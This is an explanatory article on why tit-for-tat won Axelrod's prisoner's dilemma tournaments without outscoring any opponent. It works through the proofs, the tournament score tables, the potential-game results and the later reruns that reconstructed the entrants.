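# How tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent

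## The game, the two tournaments and the puzzle

Tit-for-tat is a rule for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player using the rule cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, organised around 1980. Axelrod invited people to write programs that would play the game, matched every program with every other, and added up the points. Tit-for-tat had the highest total both times, although it never outscored its opponent in any match.

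### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in about 1950, and A. W. Tucker formalised it shortly afterwards. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately. Each can keep silent, or confess against the other and hope for a lighter sentence. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. If both confess, neither confession is worth much to the prosecutor, and both prisoners do worse than if they had kept silent. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

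Game theorists usually replace the prison terms with points. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used what are now the conventional values, with the row player's points first in each cell:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are written as T (temptation, 5 points for defecting alone), R (reward, 3 points for joint cooperation), P (punishment, 1 point for joint defection) and S (sucker's payoff, 0 points for cooperating alone).

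If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the opponent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in either case, and the opponent can reason the same way. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this conflict. Axelrod's definition adds a second condition, R > (T + S)/2, which stops the players from escaping the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. With his values, a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 points a move, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation.

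### Repetition, the discount parameter and tit-for-tat

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a single round. Repeating the game can provide one, because a player who defects now may lose the opponent's cooperation later. But if both players know in advance which move is last, repetition gives them no reason to cooperate. Neither can be punished for defecting on the last move, so both defect. Their choices on the next-to-last move then cannot affect what follows, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first.

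That argument starts from a known last move, which a match with an uncertain end does not have. Axelrod used a discount parameter, w, for the worth of the next move relative to the present one. He argued that w is below 1 because people value a gain less the longer they must wait for it, and because there is always some chance that the players will not meet again. One can therefore also read w as the probability that the match continues. A payoff of 1 point on every move is worth 1 + w + w² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − w). With w = 0.9, that is 10 points, and steady cooperation at 3 points a move is worth 30.

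Against an opponent who uses tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout is worth 30 when w = 0.9, more than either steady defection or alternation. Defecting throughout earns 5 on the first move and 1 on each later move, which is worth 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 26.3. If w falls to 0.3, steady defection is worth more than cooperation, about 5.4 against 4.3. Axelrod proved that a player facing tit-for-tat can do no better than to play it too if and only if w is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With his payoffs these are 1/2 and 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3.

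Axelrod also proved that when w is high enough, no rule, including tit-for-tat, is best against every opponent. The best reply to always defect, the rule that defects on every move, is to do the same. The best reply to a rule that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever is never to defect. Even the best opening move therefore depends on the opponent. Because a rule's success depends on the rules it plays against, Axelrod ran a tournament to find out what would do well among rules that informed people had written.

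### Two ways to measure success

A match is one series of moves between two entrants (Axelrod calls it a game). In a five-move match between tit-for-tat and always defect, tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and gets 0 while its opponent gets 5. Both defect on the other four moves and get 1 each, so always defect wins 9 to 4.

A player's margin is its own points minus the opponent's, so always defect has a margin of +5 here and tit-for-tat has −5. The joint score, the total of both players' points, is 13. If tit-for-tat instead plays someone who cooperates on all five moves, the match ends 15 to 15, with a margin of 0 for each player and a joint score of 30.

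Of the two opponents, the cooperator had the higher absolute payoff, meaning a player's own points whatever anyone else receives, with 15 points to the defector's 9. The defector had the higher relative payoff, meaning a player's points compared with those of others, because it finished 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat while the cooperator finished level with it. Relative payoff can be the margin over a single opponent, as it is here, or a comparison with a whole field of rivals.

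### The first tournament

In 1979 Axelrod asked game theorists for programs, recruiting mostly people who had published on game theory or the prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. He added a fifteenth, RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability on each move. The programs competed in a round robin, each playing every other program and a copy of itself. Every match lasted exactly 200 moves, and the contestants knew this. Axelrod ran the round robin five times to get steadier averages, for a total of 120,000 moves.

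Axelrod ranked the entrants by total score, the points each had collected over all its matches. The rules told contestants to maximise this total. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that the rules did not mention winning individual matches. Amnon Rapoport had been a contestant himself, but he is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.

If both players cooperate on all 200 moves, each gets 600 points. If both defect on all 200, each gets 200. A player can score anywhere from 0 to 1,000, but most scores fell between 200 and 600.

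Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, came first with an average of 504.5 points per match. A program by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.4, and Rudy Nydegger's came third with 485.5. RANDOM finished last with 276.3. Tit-for-tat was also the shortest program, at four statements, while the longest, at 77, finished fourteenth.

The result surprised Axelrod, although most contestants already knew about tit-for-tat. They had received a description of a preliminary tournament in which it came second, and many tried to improve on its principle. None of their versions scored as well as the original.

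### The second tournament

Axelrod then sent out a detailed analysis of these results and called for new entries, mainly through announcements in journals for users of small computers. He received 62 entries from six countries, and adding RANDOM brought the field to 63. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. They could design their programs around the lessons of the first round, as Axelrod (1980) stressed in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, his original report on the second tournament. Anyone could submit any program, including somebody else's, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat.

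The main change in the second tournament was to the length of the matches. In the first, everyone had known that move 200 would be the last, and some programs defected just before the end. For the second, Axelrod announced that each move would have a 0.00346 chance of ending the match (w = 0.99654), which gives a median length of 200 moves. In practice he drew five lengths at random beforehand and used the same five for every pair. His 1980 report lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 moves) and an average of 151, from which Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, infer that the fifth was 156. In a match of average length, each player scores 453 points if both always cooperate and 151 if both always defect.

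Tit-for-tat won again, with an average of 434.73 points. Danny C. Champion's program was second with 433.88 and Otto Borufsen's third with 431.77. The field as a whole also did better, averaging 2.60 points a move, up from 2.10 in the first tournament.

Tit-for-tat's lead of less than one point per match was small, and chance affected the scores because some programs chose their moves partly at random. The first tournament cannot be rerun, because its code is lost and only the published report survives. For the second, the entrants' Fortran programs survive, but the final code that ran the event does not. Knight and colleagues got the old programs working again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63 per cent of the replays and Borufsen's program in about 31 per cent. Champion's program dropped to twelfth place on average. Knight and colleagues had corrected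 a variable in its code that lacked a starting value, and they could not tell whether the fault had affected the original event. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner of that field, but Borufsen's program could well have won with a different set of random numbers.

### The puzzle

Axelrod ranked programs by the points they scored, but most competitions do not choose winners this way. Football leagues, for example, rank teams by match results rather than by goals scored over the season. Rapoport and colleagues therefore used the first tournament's scores to count how many opponents each entrant had outscored, excluding matches between a program and its own copy. Some of their counts appear below, beside the points Axelrod reported.

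| Place by points | Entry | Average points per match | Opponents outscored (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit-for-tat | 504.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.4 | 11 |
| 3 | Nydegger | 485.5 | 1 |
| 6 | Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 477.8 | 10 |
| 11 | Feld | 327.6 | 12 |
| 15 | RANDOM | 276.3 | 1 |

Scott Feld's program outscored 12 of its 14 opponents but came eleventh in points. Tit-for-tat came first in points and last in wins. Across the whole field, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

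Tit-for-tat won the tournament even though, averaged over the five runs, it outscored none of its 14 opponents. It tied seven of them, five at 600 to 600 and two at 597 to 597, and lost to the other seven. Five programs, including Tideman and Chieruzzi's, beat it by 5 points each, and an entry whose author withheld their name beat it by 3. RANDOM, which ignored its opponents' moves, beat it by 442 to 441. Over the 14 pairings, tit-for-tat scored 6,968 points and its opponents scored 6,997 against it.

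Tit-for-tat again had the highest overall payoff in the second tournament, which had a larger field, and again did no better than tie with any single opponent. Axelrod wrote that it "never once scored better in a game than the other player" and that its design makes doing so impossible.

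## Why tit-for-tat can never finish a match ahead

Axelrod explained that tit-for-tat "lets the other player defect first" and never defects more often than the other player has, so it ends a match level with its opponent or slightly behind. The full argument also gives the exact size of the deficit, which readers can check against the tournament scores.

### The proof for a match of fixed length

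If both players make the same choice on a move, they earn the same, either 3 points each or 1 point each, and the gap between their totals does not change. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0, which moves the gap by 5 points in the defector's favour. The opponent's final lead is therefore 5 times the difference between its number of lone defections and tit-for-tat's. Joint defections add equally to both players' counts, so this difference is the same if all defections are counted.

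In a match of n moves, tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, and its moves 2 to n are the opponent's moves 1 to n − 1. Every defection by the opponent leads to exactly one by tit-for-tat, except a defection on move n, because the match ends before tit-for-tat can copy it. Write dₜ = 1 if the opponent defects on move t and dₜ = 0 if it cooperates. Then:

opponent's lead = (T − S) × [(d₁ + … + dₙ) − (d₁ + … + dₙ₋₁)] = (T − S) × dₙ

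All the terms cancel except the last, so tit-for-tat finishes 5 points behind if the opponent defected on the final move and ties otherwise.

The same is true after every move, because any move could have been the last. In the six moves below, C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | D | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C | D |
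| Opponent's total | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat's total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Opponent's lead | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The opponent takes a 5-point lead on move 2 and cannot gain another 5 points while tit-for-tat is defecting. To get tit-for-tat to cooperate again, the opponent must cooperate once while tit-for-tat defects, as it does on move 4, and it loses its lead on that move. It can then defect alone again on move 5, but this only restores the 5-point lead.

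The proof makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses its moves. Even a program that knew it was facing tit-for-tat and planned the whole match in advance could finish no more than 5 points ahead. This limit equals T − S, whatever the values of R and P, and it can be large with other payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, which Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah had used in experiments. In that game, an opponent that defects only on the last move finishes 100 points ahead, while 200 moves of mutual cooperation earn each player only 200. With Axelrod's payoffs, the same defection produces a gap of 5 points in a match where steady cooperation earns 600.

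The cooperative first move is essential. Suppose a player defected first and then copied its opponent. Against someone who always cooperates, it would gain 5 points on the first move, cooperate from then on and finish 5 points ahead.

### Checking the proof against the tournament scores

Axelrod published the first tournament's scores as averages over five runs of each pairing. In each run, tit-for-tat's opponent should finish 5 points ahead if it defects on move 200, the last move, and level otherwise. Its average lead in points therefore equals the number of those five runs in which it defected on the last move.

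| Opponent | Tit-for-tat's average | Opponent's average | Lead, and runs ending in the opponent's defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 595 | 600 | 5 |
| Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 595 | 600 | 5 |
| Feld | 280 | 285 | 5 |
| Joss | 225 | 230 | 5 |
| Tullock | 279 | 284 | 5 |
| Name withheld | 359 | 362 | 3 |
| RANDOM | 441 | 442 | 1 |
| Each of the other seven | 597 or 600 | the same | 0 |

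All the gaps are whole numbers between 0 and 5, as the proof requires, and they add up to 29 points, the total by which tit-for-tat's opponents outscored it. RANDOM's lead of 1 point was a little low, since it defects on about half of its moves and its lead would average 2.5 points over many runs.

The 600 to 595 results fit a pattern in which the opponent cooperates for 198 moves and defects on the last two. The first defection earns the opponent 5 points and tit-for-tat 0, and the second earns each of them 1. The opponent gets 6 points from the two moves, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. Defecting therefore added nothing to the score of either program that did this, but it lowered tit-for-tat's score by 5 points.

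Johann Joss's program lost far more points while gaining the same lead. It followed tit-for-tat, except that 10 per cent of the time it defected after the opponent had cooperated. In one match with tit-for-tat, which Axelrod printed move by move, both players cooperated for five moves. Joss's program defected on move 6, tit-for-tat copied it on move 7, and the two then took turns defecting alone. On move 25, when it was tit-for-tat's turn to defect, Joss's program randomly defected again, and from then on both defected on every move. Joss's program had defected alone ten times and tit-for-tat nine times, so it won the match 241 to 236.

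A lead can also disappear long before the end. Leslie Downing's program always defected on its first two moves because it initially assumed that its opponent would not respond to what it did. This put it 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat after move 2. If it then cooperated for the other 198 moves, it lost that lead on move 3, when tit-for-tat copied its second defection. Each player would have earned 6 points over the first three moves, instead of the 9 from mutual cooperation, and 597 over the match, which is the score Axelrod reported for both.

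### When later moves count for less

In a match with a discount parameter w, each move is worth w times the one before. Let D be the opponent's discounted count of defections, in which a defection on move 1 counts as 1, on move 2 as w, on move 3 as w², and so on. Tit-for-tat makes the same defections one move later, when each is worth w times as much, so its own discounted count is wD. The gap between the counts is D − wD, and therefore:

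opponent's lead = (T − S)(1 − w)D

With w = 0.9, always defect has a discounted count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the formula gives a lead of 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. Adding up the payoffs gives the same lead, since always defect totals 14 and tit-for-tat, which gets 0 instead of 5 on the first move, totals 9.

Other opponents get smaller leads. One that alternates, starting with a defection, has a discounted count of defections of 5.26 and leads by 2.63, with 26.32 points against 23.68. One that defects only on the first move leads by 0.5, because it gains 5 points at full value and loses 5 points one move later, when they are worth 4.5.

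Since D cannot exceed 1/(1 − w), the opponent's lead always lies between 0 and 5, however close w is to 1. If w is the chance that the match continues after each move, the chance that move t is the last is wᵗ⁻¹(1 − w), so (1 − w)D is the chance that the opponent defects on the last move. Its expected lead is 5 points times that chance. This is the fixed-length result, with a probability in place of a known last move.

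Match lengths in the second tournament were not announced, so no program could plan to defect on the last move, although one that defected often would still end many matches with a defection. Tit-for-tat could lose by at most 5 points in any match, from the shortest, at 63 moves, to the longest, at 308.

### The games in which copying is safe

Copying the opponent's last move does not give the same protection in every game. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, worked out exactly which symmetric two-player games provide it. In a symmetric game, both players have the same actions and the same payoffs. They defined tit-for-tat as copying the opponent's previous action after any opening action. They called a rule "essentially unbeatable" if no opponent can ever build up a total lead larger than the largest gap a single round can produce, even if the opponent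 is infinitely patient and knows in advance everything the copying player will do.

By their theorem, tit-for-tat has this protection in exact potential games and in no others. A game is an exact potential game if a single function of the two players' actions, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions.

The prisoner's dilemma has such a function. The potential is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when only one defects, and 3 when both defect. Switching from cooperation to defection against a cooperator raises a player's score by 2 points, from 3 to 5, and the potential also rises by 2, from 0 to 2. Against a defector, the same switch raises the player's score by 1 point, from 0 to 1, and the potential also rises by 1, from 2 to 3.

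For symmetric games, an equivalent condition makes the link with tit-for-tat easier to see. A symmetric game is an exact potential game if and only if one can give every action x a number f(x) such that a player using x against y earns f(x) − f(y) more than the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, f is 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. When the opponent plays x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, tit-for-tat plays its opening action y₀, then x₀, then x₁. The opponent's total lead is then:

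[f(x₀) − f(y₀)] + [f(x₁) − f(x₀)] + … + [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ) − f(y₀)

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the gap that the opponent's last action would produce against tit-for-tat's opening action. This gap cannot be larger than the largest gap in one round.

The proof in the other direction uses an opponent who repeats a cycle of three actions. If the cycle gains points on tit-for-tat, the opponent can keep repeating it and build an unlimited lead. If it loses points, the same three actions in reverse order gain as many, because the score difference in each round changes sign. Tit-for-tat can therefore be essentially unbeatable only if every such cycle has a net gain of zero. Duersch and his co-authors show that this condition makes the game an exact potential game.

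They also give a game with actions A, B and C that fails the test. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player uses A** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Player uses B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **Player uses C** | 0, −1 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the opponent repeats the cycle A, B, C. Tit-for-tat is always one move behind. When the opponent plays B, tit-for-tat plays A, and the opponent loses 1 point. When the opponent plays C, tit-for-tat plays B, and the opponent gets 10. When the opponent returns to A, tit-for-tat plays C, and the opponent loses another point. Tit-for-tat gets 0 each time, so the opponent gains 8 points on it every three moves. After two cycles the opponent leads by 16, more than the largest single-round gap of 10.

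Tit-for-tat is vulnerable here because it copies even an action that has just done badly. On the last step of the cycle, the opponent plays A against C and earns less than tit-for-tat, which still switches to A. Imitate-if-better copies the opponent's last action only if the opponent earned more than the rule itself did in that round. Once this rule reaches C it never leaves, since neither A nor B earns more against C than C earns against them. It is essentially unbeatable in this game although the game has no potential, so the theorem's "only if" holds for tit-for-tat but not for every form of imitation.

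When a game has only two actions, an opponent can't gain on tit-for-tat by leading it through a cycle of actions. The opponent can move it from one action to the other and back, but the second switch loses exactly what the first one gained. Every symmetric game with two actions per player is therefore an exact potential game. One example is chicken, in which each player swerves or goes straight. In the version that Duersch and colleagues use, going straight against a player who swerves earns 4 points to 1, and no opponent can finish more than 3 points ahead of tit-for-tat. Some games with many actions are also exact potential games, including a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls linearly with their combined output.

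### Equal average scores

The opponent's lead of at most 5 points comes to no more than 0.025 points a move over 200 moves, and its average over an endless match is zero. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, connected this result with zero-determinant strategies, which let a player force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. Some of these strategies enforce unequal scores. Ueda proved that, in an endlessly repeated symmetric two-player game, tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy if and only if the game is an exact potential game, and that it then enforces equal average scores.

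The long-run averages can be equal even though the tournament table shows gaps and the discounted scores are 14 and 9, because Ueda's average gives no extra weight to early moves and a single last move does not affect it. Equal averages also mean that tit-for-tat cannot do better than its opponent in the long run. As Ueda writes, "TFT can also never win".

Ueda illustrates the theorem with two games that differ in one pairing of actions. In both, one player's gain is the other's loss, action 3 wins 1 point against action 1, and action 2 wins 1 point against action 3. In the first game, action 2 also wins 2 points against action 1. An opponent who cycles through actions 1, 3 and 2 then gains 1 point on each of two steps and loses 2 points on returning to action 1, so both players average 0. In the second game, actions 1 and 2 draw, so the opponent loses nothing on returning to action 1 and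 averages 2/3 of a point a move, while tit-for-tat averages −2/3. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can do better still by always playing whatever beats its own previous move.

Imitate-if-better is also essentially unbeatable in the prisoner's dilemma, but unlike tit-for-tat, it can finish a match ahead. If it opens with a defection against a player who always cooperates, it keeps defecting because the cooperator never outscores it, and its lead grows by 5 points with every move.

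These results concern two players. Ueda points out that tit-for-tat has no single definition in games with more players. Some other forms of imitation do extend to these games, and *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) proves that unbeatable imitation rules exist in one class of games with several players.

### Unbeatable rules that score badly

Always defect is at least as hard to beat as tit-for-tat. No opponent can defect alone against it, so no opponent ever finishes ahead of it, even by 5 points. Duersch and colleagues place it in the same class of essentially unbeatable rules as tit-for-tat. A rule belongs to this class if it copies the opponent's last action whenever the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise either copies that action or repeats its own. Always defect meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma because its opponent never earns more than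 it does in any round. Yet when w = 0.9, two players who always defect score only 10 points each, compared with 30 each for two who use tit-for-tat.

The first tournament included another member of the class, James Friedman's program, which cooperated until its opponent defected once and then defected for the rest of the match. In the published averages, no opponent finished more than 5 points ahead of it. Unlike tit-for-tat, it beat some opponents heavily, including RANDOM by 598 to 108. But it came seventh, with an average of 473.4 points to tit-for-tat's 504.5, so the limit on how far an opponent can get ahead cannot on its own explain why tit-for-tat came first.

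### Errors

The proof depends on tit-for-tat copying its opponent's moves correctly. Suppose that, because it misreads a move or carries out its own choice wrongly, it defects F times after the opponent has cooperated (false alarms) and cooperates M times after the opponent has defected (misses). The opponent's lead then becomes 5 × (dₙ + M − F), where dₙ is again 1 if the opponent defected on the last move. Tit-for-tat finishes ahead whenever the false alarms outnumber the misses by more than dₙ. The opponent's own errors don't affect the formula, which holds for any moves the opponent makes.

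If tit-for-tat sometimes misreads moves, it can finish more than 5 points behind, or even ahead, depending on the opponent. In a match of 200 moves in which it misreads 1 per cent of its opponent's moves, it makes about two mistakes. Against a player who always cooperates, both mistakes would lead it to defect, and it would finish about 10 points ahead. Against one who always defects, both would lead it to cooperate, and it would finish about 15 points behind instead of 5.

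Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misperceive each of the other's choices. Players defected much more, but tit-for-tat still had the highest score. A single misperception could start a long run of retaliation in which the two players took turns defecting, and a second misperception often ended it.

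## How a rule that wins no match gets the highest total

A player's score in a match depends on how many points the two players earned between them and on how they divided those points:

own score = ½ × joint score + ½ × margin

The formula holds for any match, because adding the difference between the two totals to their sum counts the player's own points twice. When Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat tit-for-tat 600 to 595, the joint score was 1,195. Half of that is 597.5. The winner finished 2.5 points above it, and tit-for-tat finished 2.5 points below.

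Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match and never trails by more than 5 points, so its score is at most 2.5 points below half of the two players' joint score.

### What each move adds to the joint score and the margin

| Move | Joint score | Player's margin | Player's own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the player defects | 5 | +5 | 5 |
| Only the opponent defects | 5 | −5 | 0 |
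| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Compared with mutual cooperation, a lone defection lowers the players' combined score by 1 point, while mutual defection lowers it by 4, or 2 points each. Three moves of mutual defection therefore lower tit-for-tat's score by 6 points, more than the 5 points by which an opponent can outscore it in a whole match.

Defecting alone can lose a player points overall when it leads to joint defections. Joss's program beat tit-for-tat by an average of 230 to 225 in the first tournament, but two steady cooperators would have earned 600 points each. Joss's program therefore scored 370 points less than it would have in a 600–600 draw.

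### The first tournament, match by match

The table below totals each entrant's scores against its 14 opponents, leaving out the match against its own copy. Axelrod published these scores as rounded averages, so the totals may be off by a few points.

| Place by points | Entry | Joint scores, total | Margins, total | Own points, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit-for-tat | 13,965 | −29 | 6,968 |
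| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 13,119 | +703 | 6,911 |
| 3 | Nydegger | 13,802 | −426 | 6,688 |
| 7 | Friedman | 12,138 | +866 | 6,502 |
| 11 | Feld | 8,740 | +596 | 4,668 |
| 12 | Joss | 8,426 | +256 | 4,341 |
| 15 | RANDOM | 11,103 | −3,713 | 3,695 |

Tit-for-tat had the highest joint total of all 15 entrants, although 11 of them had a better total margin. Friedman's program had the best margin but came seventh. The eight entrants with the highest joint totals were also the top eight by points.

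Large margins still matter. RANDOM had a much higher joint total than Feld's and Joss's programs, but its opponents outscored it by 3,713 points, which lowered its own score by half that amount and put it last. Nydegger's program had the second-highest joint total but lost 213 points through its margins, mostly because Downing's program beat it 398 to 158. Tit-for-tat lost 14.5 points this way over the whole tournament.

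Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 11 of its 14 matches, tied one and lost two by one point each. It gained 366 more points than tit-for-tat from its margins but 423 fewer from its joint scores, which left it 57 behind. Against a copy of itself, tit-for-tat scored 600 and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 596, so the final gap was 61 points, or about 4 points a match.

Three opponents account for most of the difference in score between the two programs. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 573 against RANDOM and 455 against the anonymous entry, 228 points more than tit-for-tat got from those two. It beat James Graaskamp's program 310 to 305, but tit-for-tat tied that program at 597 and so scored 287 points more. Without that 287-point difference, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have won the tournament.

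The top eight programs were the ones Axelrod called nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, leaving aside the last few moves. All eight scored between 594 and 602 in their matches with one another. Their order therefore depended on their scores against the other seven entrants, especially Graaskamp's and Downing's programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers.

Feld's and Joss's programs were the only two that no opponent outscored. Each won 12 matches and tied two. Rapoport and colleagues credit Joss's program with 10 wins, but Axelrod's published scores show 12. The two programs came eleventh and twelfth, with average joint scores of 624 and 602 a match, compared with 998 for tit-for-tat.

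*Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), a study of strategies for endlessly repeated games, explains such results by noting that fierce strategies beat tit-for-tat by a little but earn far less than it does when they play one another. Feld's and Joss's programs did score only 236 each in their match, but Feld's program fell behind tit-for-tat mostly in its matches with cooperative programs. It averaged 287 points against the eight nice entrants and 396 against the other six. Against the seven nice programs other than tit-for-tat, it scored 2,010 points and tit-for-tat scored 4,190. That difference of 2,180 is 95 per cent of the 2,300 points by which tit-for-tat finished ahead of Feld's program, leaving out matches between copies. These seven opponents would have cooperated for at least 198 moves with a player who did the same, so Feld's program gave up about 300 points a match to win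 most of these matches by 6 points or fewer.

Tit-for-tat's first place is less secure than this pattern. Programmers have rebuilt the entrants, whose code is lost, from Axelrod's sometimes vague descriptions for the open-source library Axelrod-Python. The library's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* presents reruns in which tit-for-tat came first, third or fourth depending on the random numbers, and reports that it usually does not win. Tit-for-tat came eighth in a rerun with 500 repetitions in *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on the blog Un peu de math. Bernard Grofman's program came first in that rerun with one match win, Stein and Amnon Rapoport's third with ten, and Nydegger's fourth with none. The same eight nice programs took the first eight places in all these reruns, in varying order.

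### A field of four

The same effect appears in a smaller field with no randomness or kingmakers. Suppose four players meet in a round robin of 200-move matches, with no player facing a copy of itself. One uses tit-for-tat, one always defects, and one uses permanent retaliation, Friedman's rule of defecting for good once the opponent has defected. The fourth uses tit-for-two-tats, which defects only if the opponent defected on each of the previous two moves.

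| | v. tit-for-tat | v. permanent retaliation | v. tit-for-two-tats | v. always defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | – | 600 | 600 | 199 | 1,399 |
| **Permanent retaliation** | 600 | – | 600 | 199 | 1,399 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 600 | 600 | – | 198 | 1,398 |
| **Always defect** | 204 | 204 | 208 | – | 616 |

Always defect wins all three of its matches, and no other rule wins any. It scores 5 points on the first move against tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation, and 5 on each of the first two moves against tit-for-two-tats. After that, both players defect until the end. A player's score is half the joint score plus half the margin. Always defect's margins total 20 points, which add 10 to its score. Half of its joint scores comes to only 606 points, 1,194 fewer than the 1,800 it would have earned from steady cooperation in all three matches.

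Tit-for-two-tats cannot win a match either, since each of its defections follows one by the opponent. It can also fall much further behind than tit-for-tat, because an opponent that defects on every other move never provokes it. But Axelrod calculated that it would have averaged 532 points against the entrants in the first tournament, more than tit-for-tat's 504.5.

### How many cooperators tit-for-tat needs

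In the field of four, every cooperative player has two others to cooperate with. Take instead n players who use tit-for-tat and m who always defect, again with 200-move matches and no self-play. Each player's total is then:

tit-for-tat: 600(n − 1) + 199m

always defect: 204n + 200(m − 1)

Tit-for-tat has the higher total when 396n > 400 + m.

A lone tit-for-tat player among m defectors always comes last. It scores 199 against each defector, while each defector scores 204 against it and 200 against every other defector, so it finishes m + 4 points behind each of them. With ten defectors, tit-for-tat totals 1,990 and each defector totals 2,004.

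Two tit-for-tat players can finish ahead of up to 391 defectors. With 391 defectors, each tit-for-tat player loses 391 matches and ties one, while each defector wins two matches and ties 390. Each tit-for-tat player totals 78,409 points and each defector 78,408. Tit-for-tat scores 1 point less against each defector than another defector would, but its 600–600 tie with the other tit-for-tat player makes up the difference. One more defector would make the totals equal.

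Axelrod's rules included self-play, which makes it easier for tit-for-tat to come first. Each tit-for-tat player gains 600 points from playing a copy of itself, while each defector gains only 200, so the condition becomes 396n > m. A single tit-for-tat player would then come first against up to 395 defectors, although only its copy would cooperate with it throughout.

In shorter matches, the gains from cooperation are smaller relative to the loss on the first move. If each match lasts k moves and no one plays against themselves, n tit-for-tat players get higher totals than m defectors when (2k − 4)n > 2k + m. With k = 10, two tit-for-tat players can beat at most 11 defectors, and with k = 2 they can't take the lead however many there are. In a large field of ten-move matches, tit-for-tat needs to make up more than 1/17 of the players, or about 6 per cent. Axelrod obtained the same fraction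 for players who meet at random when w = 0.9, because receiving the same payoff on every move is then worth ten times a single payoff. At 200 moves the required share falls to 1/397, about a quarter of 1 per cent.

Axelrod proved a result about populations that corresponds to the two cases of one player and several. A population that always defects can resist newcomers with any other strategy if they arrive one at a time, but a cluster of newcomers can displace it. With w = 0.9, a cluster of tit-for-tat players does better than the defectors around it if more than 1/21 of its members' interactions are with each other.

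### The second tournament

Tit-for-tat averaged 434.73 points a match in the second tournament, 18.27 fewer than the 453 it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. The margins by which it trailed its opponents can account for at most 2.5 points of that shortfall, so at least 15.77 came from lost cooperation.

Axelrod found that an entrant's scores against just five of the 63 programs accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in overall average between entrants. Tit-for-tat scored the full 453 against three of the five, and 452 and 446 against the other two.

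Paul Harrington's program shows how trying to do better than tit-for-tat could lower a program's score. It was a version of tit-for-tat that also tested whether it could defect without retaliation. It defected on move 37 and then more and more often, unless the opponent retaliated at once. One of the five representative programs, by Jonathan Pinkley, estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each possible outcome and chose its moves accordingly. As Harrington's program defected more often, these estimates stopped favoring cooperation with it. Harrington's program scored 37.2 points less against Pinkley's than tit-for-tat did. It still came eighth, the best place for any program that was not nice.

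Robert Leyland's program scored 90 points more against Pinkley's than tit-for-tat did. But it scored 189 and 101 points fewer than tit-for-tat against two of the other representative programs, and it came 49th. Axelrod calculated that if programs like Pinkley's had been five times as common, Leyland's would have come first and tit-for-tat second.

When Knight and colleagues reconstructed this tournament, tit-for-tat's total was almost the same. It averaged 2.878 points a move over their replays, or 434.6 points over 151 moves. They compared how often the two players in each pairing cooperated, rather than counting match wins. Tit-for-tat cooperated on 92.2 per cent of its moves and, because it copies its opponent, at practically the same rate as each opponent.

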